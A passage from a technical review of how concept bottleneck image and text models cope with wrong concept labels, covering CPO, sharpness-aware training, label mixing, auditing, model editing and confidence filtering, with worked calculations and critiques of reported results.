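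For a single concept with recorded label $c$ and drawn value $c'$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to $c$ for image $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The prior $\pi_0$ is an initial guess about the concept. Penaloza and colleagues mostly use a prior that favours neither value, so it cancels out.

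Write $\pi$ for the probability of the recorded label. If the draw matches the label, the loss is always $\ln 2$, and a constant has no gradient. If the draw differs, the loss becomes $-\ln \pi$, which is the ordinary cross-entropy. The draw differs with probability $1-\pi$, so the expected gradient is

$$-(1-\pi) \times (1-\pi)$$

The first factor is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the concept's logit (its output before conversion to a probability). CPO multiplies this gradient by $1-\pi$.

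### Does a smaller gradient make wrong labels less influential?

Penaloza and colleagues prove that replacing correct labels with wrong ones changes CPO's gradient less than it changes the cross-entropy gradient. The proof works because CPO's gradients are smaller in general. Halving the cross-entropy loss would also make its gradient change less, but it wouldn't make a model any better at ignoring errors. To judge robustness, we need to know how strongly wrong labels affect training compared with correct ones.

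| Model's probability for the recorded label | Cross-entropy gradient | CPO gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Suppose a model has learned to give "large" a probability of 0.9 for ravens. A correctly labelled raven is in the bottom row of the table, and a raven wrongly labelled "not large" is in the top row. The wrong label pulls 9 times as hard as the right one with cross-entropy, and 81 times as hard with CPO.

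Penaloza and colleagues also argue that CPO helps because a draw sometimes matches a wrong label, and the model then doesn't learn from that label. For these ravens, this happens with 10% of the wrong labels, but also with 90% of the right ones.

CPO can still reach the right yes-or-no decisions. With unlimited data, the pulls from right and wrong labels balance at some score $p$ for a concept that is certainly present. For cross-entropy, this score is $1-\gamma$. For CPO, it satisfies

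$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}}$$

At $\gamma = 0.2$, cross-entropy gives a score of 0.8 and CPO gives 0.67. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the scores are 0.6 and 0.55. Both methods put the concept on the right side of 0.5 and rank the images in the same order, but CPO compresses the scores more. (This calculation uses the expected gradient. In their experiments, Penaloza and colleagues also let gradients pass through the random draws, which might change the result.)

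The theory therefore gives no reason to expect better concepts from CPO, so any advantage must come from how a real network trains on limited data. Joint training is one likely source, because CPO reduces the influence of the concept labels on the concept predictor $g$ and so increases that of the species labels, which were correct in these experiments. A smaller weight $\lambda$ on the cross-entropy loss might have much the same effect, but the researchers tried only 1, 5 and 10.

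In a test with sequential training, where the species labels can't influence $g$, CPO's advantage on CUB without added noise shrank from 4.7 percentage points to 1.1, which fits this explanation.

### How well CPO worked

The most detailed results come from the experiment in which Penaloza and colleagues changed labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours. These are the figures for standard bottleneck models on CUB:

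| Groups changed | Task accuracy, cross-entropy | Task accuracy, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

CPO preserved task accuracy much better than it preserved the quality of the concept predictions. With 40% of the groups changed, task accuracy was only 2 points lower than with no changes, but concept AUC fell by 0.26, almost as much as with cross-entropy. The model still identified 78% of birds despite such poor concept predictions, so it was probably using information about the species other than the concepts. We'd expect this if CPO works partly by giving the species labels more influence.

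The pattern was reversed on AwA2. With 40% of the groups changed, both methods classified about 88% of the animals correctly, but concept AUC was 0.89 with CPO and 0.74 with cross-entropy. The 0.89 is hard to interpret because CPO scored only 0.85 when fewer groups were changed.

In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues flipped CUB's labels based on the original labellers' confidence. They flipped 10% of the labels with the highest confidence rating, 20% of those with the next highest, and so on. Task accuracy was 79.3% with CPO and 73.3% with cross-entropy, and concept AUC was 0.91 with CPO and 0.88 with cross-entropy. CPO had most of this six-point lead in accuracy before the flips, which lowered accuracy by only 2 points with cross-entropy and 0.7 with CPO. The cross-entropy result also varied by about 3 points between runs.

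CPO had another advantage in the comparison, because the researchers replaced a random 25% of the predicted concepts with their labels when training the CPO models, but not when training the standard cross-entropy models. This accustoms $f$ to corrected values, which may partly explain why CPO models on CUB and CelebA kept nearly all of their benefit from interventions until the noise rate reached 40%.

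Concept embedding models allow a fairer comparison, because they had this extra training whichever loss was used. When 40% of the groups in CUB were changed, CPO raised the models' task accuracy from 66.7% to 73.6% and their concept AUC from 0.61 to 0.72. When only 10% were changed, CPO still raised task accuracy but slightly lowered concept AUC.

CPO models also made less confident predictions. In one example, a standard model gave a bird's "white underparts" a score of 1.00, then 0.01 after the researchers covered the bird, so it was almost certain both times. The CPO model's score went from 0.71 to 0.53. Across many photographs, though, hiding part of the image raised uncertainty by only modestly different amounts under the two losses. CPO's extra compression would make its scores look less certain in any case.

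CPO costs almost nothing to try. It adds no parameters, and a pass through the training data took 1.19 minutes instead of 1.13.

### Sharpness-aware training

An ordinary training step calculates the gradient at the current weights and moves a short way downhill. SAM calculates it twice. The first gradient gives a trial step uphill, of length $\rho$, to nearby weights where the loss is higher:

$$\varepsilon = \rho\, \frac{\nabla L(w)}{\lVert \nabla L(w) \rVert}$$

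The second gradient, taken at those worse weights, updates the original ones, with step size $\eta$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + \varepsilon)$$

This favours weights in flat regions, where neighbouring weights also have a low loss, over weights in narrow valleys. However, each step takes about twice as long.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced SAM and reported a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with labels flipped at random. SAM did better than all but one of the earlier methods designed for wrong labels.

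Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) makes training more robust to wrong labels, but perhaps not because it finds flat minima. In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out that accuracy under label noise peaks in the middle of training, long before the weights converge. Correct labels have patterns in common, so a network fits them first and memorises the wrong ones later. With SAM, the network fits more of the correct labels before it starts to memorise. When 30% of the labels in CIFAR-10 were wrong, the best test accuracy with SAM was 17% higher than with ordinary training.

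In a linear model, if SAM takes a separate uphill step for each example, it shifts the model's logit away from the recorded label by a constant. If that constant is 1, the gradient for a correct label with $\pi = 0.9$ grows from 0.10 to 0.23, while the gradient for a wrong label with $\pi = 0.1$ grows only from 0.90 to 0.96. The wrong label's gradient is then 4 times as large as the correct label's, instead of 9 times. SAM therefore changes the relative influence of wrong labels in the opposite direction from CPO.

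In deep networks, however, this reweighting alone barely improved on ordinary training when Baek and colleagues split SAM into two parts. Nearly all the benefit came from the other part, the change in how the network's output responds to its weights. In a simple two-layer network, this part acts roughly like a penalty on large activations and large last-layer weights. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident, so the examples it already fits keep contributing to the gradient. Adding such a penalty to ordinary training recovered much, but not all, of SAM's benefit.

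*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) offers a complementary explanation at the level of individual weights. Where wrong labels dominate the gradient for a weight, SAM amplifies the correct labels' contribution more, which slows memorisation.

None of this prevents memorisation permanently. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) reports that networks trained with SAM on 60% random labels eventually began to fit the wrong labels too, so practitioners still have to stop training before that happens.

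### What SAM did for concept bottleneck models

Park and colleagues extended the two-layer analysis to bottleneck models and then tested SAM on their independently trained models:

| Dataset | Training | Task accuracy at $\gamma = 0$ | at $\gamma = 0.2$ | at $\gamma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Ordinary | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% |
| CUB | SAM | 79.0% | 54.2% | 5.0% |
| AwA2 | Ordinary | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |
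| AwA2 | SAM | 87.8% | 85.7% | 46.5% |

On CUB, SAM improved the model without making it more robust. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the ordinary model's score by 24.0 points and the SAM model's by 24.8. SAM did reduce the damage on AwA2, where the same noise lowered the score by 4.1 points with ordinary training and 2.0 with SAM.

SAM also reduced the damage from wrong labels on CUB when Park and colleagues used other image networks. At 20% noise, it raised task accuracy from 49.1% to 60.6% with ResNet-18 and from 31.1% to 47.3% with the vision transformer. With clean labels, it added only 4 points for either network. At 40% noise, none of the independently trained CUB models was usable, with or without SAM, probably because CUB has too few photographs of each species.

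SAM raised overall concept accuracy by less than one percentage point in the main experiments, with most of the improvement in the susceptible concepts. On CUB, accuracy on these concepts rose from 66.5% to 70.3% at 20% noise and from 39.6% to 43.7% at 40% noise, while accuracy on the other concepts stayed at about 99%. This is encouraging because the susceptible group includes the concepts with the most weight in the answers, but at 40% noise its accuracy was still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

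Joint training again left a gap between task accuracy and concept accuracy. On AwA2 at 40% noise, SAM raised the joint model's task accuracy from 81.7% to 86.6%, but its concept accuracy only from 57.4% to 58.9%.

SAM also improves accuracy when people correct some of the concepts. When a person corrected the ten most uncertain concepts in each CUB photograph, SAM raised task accuracy from 82.0% to 85.1% at 20% noise and from 10.7% to 12.4% at 40% noise.

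### Other losses designed for wrong labels

Park and colleagues compared SAM with two older remedies. Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05, so training no longer rewards complete certainty. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term in which the prediction and the label swap roles. In practice, this term is proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the given label, so the penalty is limited even when $\pi$ is close to 0. Its gradient is proportional to $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is the same for $\pi = 0.1$ and $\pi = 0.9$. When the model is confident, this term therefore gives a wrong label no more influence on training than a right one.

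The table adds their results for ordinary training, which come from a separate experiment. Each cell gives task accuracy, then concept accuracy, on CUB.

| Training | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ | $\gamma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.3% / 96.5% | 57.7% / 93.8% | 50.3% / 91.6% | 23.3% / 89.1% |
| Label smoothing | 72.8% / 95.9% | 60.4% / 91.3% | 46.8% / 86.5% | 15.0% / 70.7% |
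| Symmetric cross-entropy | 70.6% / 95.0% | 60.5% / 91.5% | 48.0% / 86.6% | 27.0% / 81.6% |
| SAM | 79.7% / 97.3% | 67.7% / 95.1% | 50.4% / 92.7% | 26.6% / 90.0% |

Park and colleagues conclude that SAM consistently outperforms the two older remedies. This holds for concept accuracy, but at 30% noise symmetric cross-entropy had slightly higher task accuracy, although its results varied by 7.5 points between runs. Surprisingly, both older remedies gave lower concept accuracy than ordinary training at every noise rate.

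The choice of settings seems to matter about as much as the choice of method. At 20% noise, SAM reached 50.4% in this comparison, the same as ordinary training, but 54.2% in the main experiment. At 10% noise, it reached 67.7% in this comparison and 61.8% in the main experiment. The researchers searched over different learning rates and values of $\rho$ in the two experiments.

### Do models that represent uncertainty cope better?

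A probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a distribution instead of a single point, and the distribution is wide when the model is unsure. Penaloza and colleagues found that ProbCBMs were still extremely sensitive to flipped labels. Some measures fell by half, including concept AUC on CUB, which dropped from 0.94 to about what random ranking would give.

The likely reason is that a ProbCBM models uncertainty about the image, not the label. Its loss still falls as it assigns higher probability to the recorded labels, whether or not they are right. Its uncertainty estimates for images were also unreliable, since they hardly changed when the researchers covered part of the bird. On AwA2, however, ProbCBMs overtook the CPO models at every noise rate once a person had corrected enough concepts.

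Stochastic concept bottleneck models (SCBMs) can use the links between concepts, so a bird's other black parts could in principle outweigh a flipped label for "black wings". In Park and colleagues' tests, however, SCBMs kept only slightly more concept accuracy than concept embedding models. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) raised SCBMs' accuracy on susceptible concepts from 56.4% to 60.1% at 40% noise but barely helped concept embedding models.

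### Mixing human and machine labels

In one test on text, the errors came from a real labeller instead of a random number generator. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, built models that judge restaurant reviews through concepts such as "food" and "service", each of which can be positive, negative or unknown. They had one set of reviews with human concept labels and another without. They used ChatGPT to label the second set and to suggest extra concepts for both.

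Their training method blends pairs of reviews. It draws a share $\lambda$ of at least one half, then mixes the network's internal representations $z$ of two reviews and their concept labels $c$ in the same proportions:

$$\hat{z} = \lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2, \qquad \hat{c} = \lambda c_1 + (1-\lambda) c_2$$

The method mixes the labels of two reviews in the same proportions as the reviews themselves. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly marks "food" as positive in one review, and a person marks it as negative in another. If the blend is 60% the first review and 40% the second, its target is 60% positive and 40% negative. The network never has to match the wrong label with full confidence, and because each review is paired with a different one each time, the error is harder to memorise.

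The table gives task accuracy, then concept accuracy, for four language models on restaurant reviews. The models, one per row, range from a small, older design to larger ones pretrained on a great deal of text.

| Network | Human labels only | With ChatGPT's labels added | With mixing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 56.5% / 86.5% | 54.5% / 83.5% | 59.7% / 88.8% |
| GPT-2 | 64.0% / 92.1% | 63.6% / 90.2% | 65.5% / 93.6% |
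| BERT | 67.3% / 93.7% | 68.2% / 89.6% | 70.6% / 94.4% |
| RoBERTa | 71.0% / 96.1% | 69.9% / 91.5% | 72.9% / 96.3% |

Adding ChatGPT's labels without mixing lowered concept accuracy for every network. With mixing, accuracy rose above what it had been before the labels were added. On movie reviews, however, where the human set contained only 100 examples, ChatGPT's labels helped even without mixing, so imperfect labels can be worth adding when there are few good ones. Mixing also made the models less sensitive to wrong corrections at test time.

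Tan and colleagues didn't try mixing on the human labels alone. Mixing examples often helps networks even when all the labels are correct, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from reducing the effect of ChatGPT's mistakes. The second set of reviews also came with correct answers, which helped ordinary networks without concepts too.

### Which remedies could work against systematic errors?

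Most of these methods rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones among similar examples. If a VLM labels every picture of water as containing a boat, all the pictures of water without a boat are labeled wrong. Training with either cross-entropy or CPO would then teach the model to confidently predict "boat" for those pictures. SAM wouldn't help either, because "water means boat" is a simple pattern that a network can learn early, just as it can learn a correct one. Giving more weight to labels that the model already fits would then strengthen the mistake.

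The tests with more realistic noise don't settle whether training can be made robust to wrong concept labels. Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels at rates that varied with the labellers' confidence, but correct labels remained in the majority at every confidence level. Park and colleagues tried several kinds of structured noise, such as flipping neighbouring concepts on the list together, and found about as much damage as from independent flips. They didn't report whether SAM reduced that damage. In another test, they flipped concept labels only for birds whose species label was also wrong, but they checked only whether uncertain concepts still tended to be susceptible ones.

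Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT decide which of CUB's concepts each species has. They report that its labels matched the reference labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure may measure overlap between the concepts marked "present". It can hardly be the share of all labels that matched, since marking every concept as absent would match most of them. The model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of birds, far more than the 50.4% identified when 20% of the labels were flipped at random.

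The labels were wrong in the same way for every bird of a species, so $f$ could use each species' list of labels as a code for that species, whether or not the list was accurate. A training method that enforces consistency would not correct these errors, because the labels are already consistent within each species.

To counter a systematic error, a model needs information that doesn't contain the same error. Tan and colleagues' human labels could provide this, if people don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. Li and Huai change the images instead. When a detector's labels for a concept are less reliable, they cut out the region where it found the concept in one training image, paste it into another, and mark the concept as present there. Pasting a boat onto a street would teach the model that boats can appear without water. But if the detector had mistaken a patch of waves for a boat, pasting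 that patch would spread the error to another image.

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) adds a few expert labels to a VLM-CBM. The method, VH-CBM, applies each expert label to other images that the VLM represents similarly, and it can choose which images to show the expert next. Its concept predictions were considerably more accurate and better calibrated than those of standard VLM-CBMs. VH-CBM should correct the VLM's mistakes about boats as long as the VLM represents pictures with boats differently from pictures with only water. If the VLM represents them almost identically, VH-CBM will also apply the expert's "boat" label to pictures with only water.

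## How can wrong labels be found and repaired?

Robust training can't reveal which labels are wrong, so people have to recheck some of the examples. A few thousand well-chosen checks are enough to show which concepts have unreliable labels. Models can then help find individual errors, and updating a trained network with a small set of corrections can take only minutes.

### Auditing a sample

An auditor should sample each concept's "present" and "absent" labels separately. In the earlier example, 500 of 10,000 images show a rare concept, but a labeller marks it as present in 925. A random sample of 96 from all 10,000 images would include only about nine of these "present" labels, too few to establish that half of them are false. If the auditor instead draws all 96 from the "present" labels, the sample gives a useful estimate of their precision, the share that are right.

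To estimate a precision $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

checks. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so 96 checks give a margin of 10 percentage points or better, whatever the precision is. For CUB's 112 concepts, this comes to about 10,800 checks, or 30 hours of work at ten seconds each.

An auditor with less time can begin by checking 20 "present" labels per concept, 2,240 in all, and then look more closely at any concept where five or more are wrong. A concept whose labels are 95% right has less than a 1% chance of being flagged this way, and one whose labels are 50% right has less than a 1% chance of being missed.

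Missed concepts are harder to count. In the same example, only 50 of the 9,075 "absent" labels are wrong, so a sample of 96 will often contain no errors. Finding none shows only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. A 3% error rate would mean roughly 280 missed cases against the 450 the labeller found, so she could still have missed almost 40% of the images that show the concept. Checking mainly the "absent" images that a trained model scores highly for the concept is more efficient, as long as the estimate of the total allows for this choice.

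The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true of CUB's voted labels. The rarest concepts belong to ten species, and every photograph of a species has the same label, so 96 checks would test only ten separate decisions. An auditor would do better to check the labels for those ten species against a field guide, then look for hidden parts in the photographs.

Checkers make mistakes too. If they are right 82% of the time, labels with a true precision of 95% will appear only 79% precise. But checkers who share the original labellers' misunderstandings will make the labels look better than they are. Giving checkers reference pictures helps, as does hiding the recorded label and the species name so that neither influences their answers.

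Annotators should also record how sure they are. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, gave three language models the attributes that CUB's workers had ticked for a bird and asked which of seven to nine species it was. Adding the workers' certainty ratings ("guessing", "probably" or "definitely") raised the models' F1 scores by 2 to 8 percentage points, although the attributes stayed the same. The ratings therefore give some information about which labels to trust, and an auditor could start with those rated "guessing".

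### Which concepts to check first

Rare concepts should be checked early because their "present" labels are the least reliable. At a prevalence of 20%, the average for CUB according to *Concepts Worth Having*, the labeller in the example would have a precision of 82%, compared with 49% for the rare concept. The rare concept also has more false "present" labels, with 475 in 10,000 images compared with 250 for a concept present in half of the images.

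The other consideration is how much a concept affects the answers. In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) ranked CUB's concepts by an estimate of how much the trained model would change without them. Removing up to ten of the highest-ranked concepts lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while removing up to ten of the lowest-ranked changed it by less than 0.005. By this measure, errors in the lowest-ranked concepts have little effect on the answers, though they still make explanations wrong.

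A ranking like this is least reliable when the labels are bad. In Park and colleagues' model of the Le Conte sparrow, "grey back" lost almost all its weight at 40% noise. An auditor who trusted that model's weights would check "grey back" last, even though wrong labels caused its low weight. A birdwatcher's list of the features that separate similar species avoids this problem.

### Correcting scores instead of labels

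If the errors are random, an audit can improve a model even if nobody corrects a single label. Let $s$ be the labeller's sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, both of which can be estimated from the audit. A concept predictor trained on these labels learns the score $\tilde\eta = s\,\eta + (1-t)(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the true probability that the concept is present. Solving for $\eta$ gives

$$\eta = \frac{\tilde\eta - (1-t)}{s + t - 1}$$

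At a noise rate of 0.4, both $s$ and $t$ are 0.6, so the correction is $(\tilde\eta - 0.4)/0.2$. In the earlier example, a small bird with black wings and a black beak had compressed scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the model misclassified it as a raven. The correction restores these scores to 0, 1 and 1, and the model correctly classifies the bird as a crow.

However, dividing by 0.2 also multiplies every other error by five, so an error of 0.05 in the predictor's score becomes an error of 0.25 in the corrected score. The formula also fails for systematic errors, because $s$ and $t$ then differ from one kind of image to another.

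### Letting a model flag suspicious labels

A trained model can help find labels that don't fit the rest of the data. The usual procedure is to split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, and compare the model's predictions for the fifth with the recorded labels. The labels being checked must be kept out of training, because the model might memorise them.

Flagging labels that the model disagrees with is more useful when label errors are common. Suppose the model is right about a concept 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the labellers' mistakes. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 68% of the flagged labels are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, the share falls to 16%, and flipping every flagged label would create far more errors than it removed. People should therefore check the flagged labels, starting with those where the model is most confident.

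This method's main weakness is that a model reproduces systematic errors instead of revealing them. If every picture of water has the label "boat", the model will learn to predict "boat" for water. CUB's voted labels cause a similar problem, because a model can match them by recognising the species. Keeping whole species out of training would make this shortcut harder, since the model couldn't have learned their concept lists.

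Bounding boxes make false "present" labels easier for people to spot. A checker can see at once that a box for "yellow eyes" is on a leaf. But an "absent" label has no box, so boxes don't help people find concepts that the detector missed.

### Updating a model after a correction

Retraining a model after people have corrected some labels can take hours, so Hu and colleagues estimate the resulting weights instead. They use influence functions, which predict how a model's weights would change if its training data changed slightly.

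At the end of training, the pulls from all the labels balance. Correcting a label changes its pull, so the weights have to move until the pulls balance again. For a linear concept layer trained with cross-entropy, the formula of Hu and colleagues becomes

$$w_{\text{new}} \approx w - H^{-1} \sum_{i \in E} (\tilde{c}_i - c_i)\, a_i$$

Here $E$ is the set of corrected labels, $\tilde{c}_i$ the old label, $c_i$ the new one, and $a_i$ the activations for that image. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the pulls change as the weights move. The sum is closely related to the quantity Schmalwasser and colleagues use to tell whether wrong labels mislead a model. If the sum is zero, the correction does not change the weights.

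A model with one adjustable number shows how accurate the estimate can be. Suppose it gives every image the same probability for a concept, and 60 of 100 labels are "present". Training gives a probability of 0.6, or a logit of 0.405, and $H$ is $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 24$. If ten of the "present" labels turn out to be false, the estimated new logit is $0.405 - 10/24 = -0.011$, or a probability of 0.497, while retraining would give exactly 0.5.

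In a concept bottleneck model, changing $g$ changes the scores that the answer predictor $f$ receives, so $f$ has to change too. Hu and colleagues edit $g$ first and then edit $f$ in the same way, using the new scores. For large networks, they replace $H$ with an approximation that is faster to compute and more stable.

To test the method, they changed one concept label in each of a random 3% of the images:

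| Dataset | F1 after retraining | Time | F1 after editing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee x-rays | 0.883 | 298 minutes | 0.881 | 2.4 minutes |
| CUB | 0.797 | 86 minutes | 0.796 | 0.7 minutes |
| CelebA | 0.383 | 305 minutes | 0.385 | 2.5 minutes |

Editing took less than 1% of the time retraining took, although the figure in the paper's text is 22–30%. Editing without the faster approximation of $H$ gave F1 scores about two to three points lower than retraining did.

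These results show that editing is fast, but very few labels were changed. One label in 3% of CUB's photographs is about one concept label in 3,700, so an unedited model might have scored just as well. Hu and colleagues don't report a score for such a model. They also tried changing labels in up to 10% of the images, which is still fewer than one label in a thousand, and the F1 score was generally within about 0.0025 of retraining. An influence function assumes small changes, so it might not work for a dataset in which a fifth of the labels were wrong.

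A test of deleting whole images gives more direct evidence that editing removes the influence of old data. Hu and colleagues used an attack designed to detect whether a model was trained on a given image. The average score was 0.064 for 200 training images and 0.049 for images the model had never seen. After the edit, the deleted images scored 0.052, so the edit removed about four fifths of the difference.

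Hu and colleagues also describe influence functions as a way to find mislabelled data, though their main experiments test editing rather than detection. The audit could supply a set of labels that people have checked. One could then estimate, for every other label, whether flipping it would improve the model's predictions on the checked set. People would next check the labels with the largest estimated improvement.

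*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so it can also add new examples. This would make corrections at test time more useful. Normally, when a birdwatcher corrects "large" for one raven, the model makes the same mistake on the next one. If her correction becomes a training label, an edit to $g$ can reduce the mistake for similar birds.

### Removing a whole concept

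Sometimes it's better to remove a concept because its labels are very bad or it is irrelevant. But deleting it from the list isn't always enough. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) point out in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* that the remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, and that a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may do badly without it.

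Their method, CBDebug, uses an expert's list of unwanted concepts to change how much each training image counts. Suppose half of the pictures show waterbirds, and 90% of all birds appear on their usual background. The expert marks "water" and "land" as unwanted. CBDebug shuffles the species labels among the images, which breaks the link with the background, and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled data from the original. If the classifier gives an image the probability $q$ of coming from the shuffled data, the image gets the weight

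$$u = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Waterbirds on water make up 45% of the original data and 25% of the shuffled data, so their ideal weight is 25/45, or 0.56. Waterbirds on land make up 5% and 25%, so their weight is 5. Each rare picture now counts nine times as much as each common one, and the background no longer helps predict the species. CBDebug also alters some of the common pictures, for example by mixing in an image of bamboo, so that training doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted examples.

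Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on models that discover their own concepts. It raised accuracy on the worst group, such as waterbirds on land, by up to 26% over the original model. The expert makes only one decision per concept, which is much less work than relabelling images. But CBDebug uses the model's own scores as labels for the background. If the "water" score responds to blue sky, it will give the wrong images extra weight.

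### Filtering labels by confidence

When a detector produces the labels, the simplest filter is to keep only its confident detections, but the confidence threshold is hard to choose. Li and Huai propose a method called ULCBM that chooses it with a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether the labels are correct.

For an image of class $y$, ULCBM starts with the boxes that the detector drew for the concepts on that class's list, $S_y$. It keeps every concept whose confidence is at least $1-\lambda$, so a higher $\lambda$ keeps more labels. Call the set of concepts it keeps $K_\lambda$. Three losses then measure the quality of this set:

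$$\ell_{\text{dis}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s \in K_\lambda} \text{sim}(x, s)}{\sum_{y' \neq y} \sum_{s \in S_{y'}} \text{sim}(x, s)}$$

$$\ell_{\text{cov}} = \frac{1}{|S_y|} \sum_{s \in S_y} \min_{s' \in K_\lambda} \varphi(s, s'), \qquad \ell_{\text{div}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\{s, s'\} \subseteq K_\lambda} \varphi(s, s')}{\sum_{\{s, s'\} \subseteq S_y} \varphi(s, s')}$$

The similarity $\text{sim}(x,s)$ measures how well the image matches a phrase, and $\varphi$ measures how different two phrases are. The discriminability loss is low if the concepts ULCBM kept match the image well compared with the concepts of other classes. The coverage loss is low if every concept on the class's list resembles one that ULCBM kept. The diversity loss is low if the kept concepts include most of the variety on the list.

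Li and Huai choose $\lambda$ by conformal risk control. They set a limit $\alpha$ for each loss and measure the average loss on $N$ calibration images. For each loss, they look for the smallest $\lambda$ at which this average is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

The small deduction allows for chance differences between the calibration images and new ones. With a limit of 0.2 and 1,200 calibration images, the average must be at most 0.1993. They use the largest of the three values of $\lambda$ so that all three limits hold. The expected losses on a new image then stay within the limits, provided that the image comes from the same source as the calibration images and that some threshold can meet the limits.

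None of the three losses depends on whether a concept is in the picture. Each one falls or stays the same as ULCBM keeps more labels, including false ones. Suppose a raven's list is "black wings", "large" and "shaggy throat", and the three phrases are equally different from one another. The diversity loss is 2/3 if ULCBM keeps the first two, and 0 if it also keeps a false detection of "shaggy throat".

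Li and Huai's limits make this a practical concern. They set the diversity limit at 0.2. A list of ten equally different concepts meets it only if at least nine are kept, since nine concepts form 36 of the 45 possible pairs. On average, an image would need labels for almost everything on its class's list, whether or not the photograph shows it. The coverage limit is also 0.2 but is much easier to meet. Two phrases with a cosine similarity of 0.7 differ by only 0.15, so keeping one concept may be enough.

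ULCBM met all three limits on CUB and on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 its discriminability loss was 0.68, within the limit of 0.7, compared with 0.88 for LaBo and 0.99 for VLG-CBM. But the printed formula seems unlikely to give 0.68. With ten classes and lists of similar length, the sum for the nine other classes should be about nine times the sum for the correct one, so the loss should be near 0.9 even if ULCBM keeps everything. The researchers may have used averages instead of sums.

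ULCBM identified 75.5% of the birds in CUB, compared with 74.4% for VLG-CBM and 63.4% for LaBo. Its accuracy on the worst species was 25%, compared with 20% for VLG-CBM and 16.7% for LaBo. CUB has about 30 test photographs per species, so ULCBM's lead over VLG-CBM on the worst species is one or two photographs. ULCBM also scored 20% before Li and Huai added their cut-and-paste images of rare concepts, so those images seem to account for the gain.

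They also count how often a model classifies an image correctly and meets all three limits on it. With ten concepts per class on CUB, ULCBM did so for 75% of images, VLG-CBM for 67% and LaBo for 69%. LaBo's figure is higher than its overall accuracy of 63.4%, so the two results must come from different settings. None of these measures compares the concept labels with labels from people.

A guarantee about truth would need human labels for the calibration images. People could mark which detections are false, and the loss could be the share of listed concepts wrongly labeled as present. This loss rises as the threshold loosens, so conformal risk control could find the loosest threshold that keeps it below a limit. A second limit, on missed concepts, would prevent the method from discarding everything. The two limits might conflict, which would mean that no threshold can make this detector good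 enough.

### Correcting labels with the known answer

Another easy way to remove false labels is to check them against the correct answers in the training data. If a model labels a crow as having a dorsal fin, a program can delete the label because no crow has one. In the example of the rare concept, suppose that exactly ten species have it and the program knows which ones. It could delete all 475 false "present" labels without anyone looking at a photograph, and precision would rise from 49% to 100%.

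However, the labels then depend on the answer, as they do with Li and Huai's class lists, so leakage is more likely. An audit against CUB's voted labels would miss this problem. A better test is to cover the relevant part of the bird and see whether the concept score changes.

The rule is riskier still when the class doesn't determine the concept. If a program deletes the label "good food" from every negative restaurant review, it will remove some mistakes, but also the correct label for a review that praises the food and complains about the service. It makes sense to use the class only to rule out impossible labels, such as fins on crows, and to have people check the merely unusual ones.

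### Spreading a few expert labels

Experts can also label a small set of images carefully and let a model extend their labels to the rest. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, in which every image has an answer but only a few have concept labels. A simple version trains a concept predictor on the few labelled images, uses it to label the others, and retrains it on all the images. But training on its own wrong labels can make the predictor more confident in them.

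VH-CBM, the method in *Concepts Worth Having*, avoids this loop because it learns the concepts only from the experts' labels. It converts each image into a list of numbers $z$ with a pretrained network such as CLIP, and ignores CLIP's own opinion about the concepts. A Gaussian process then predicts each concept for a new image from the labelled images near it. The influence of a labelled image $a$ on an image $b$ depends on the distance between their lists:

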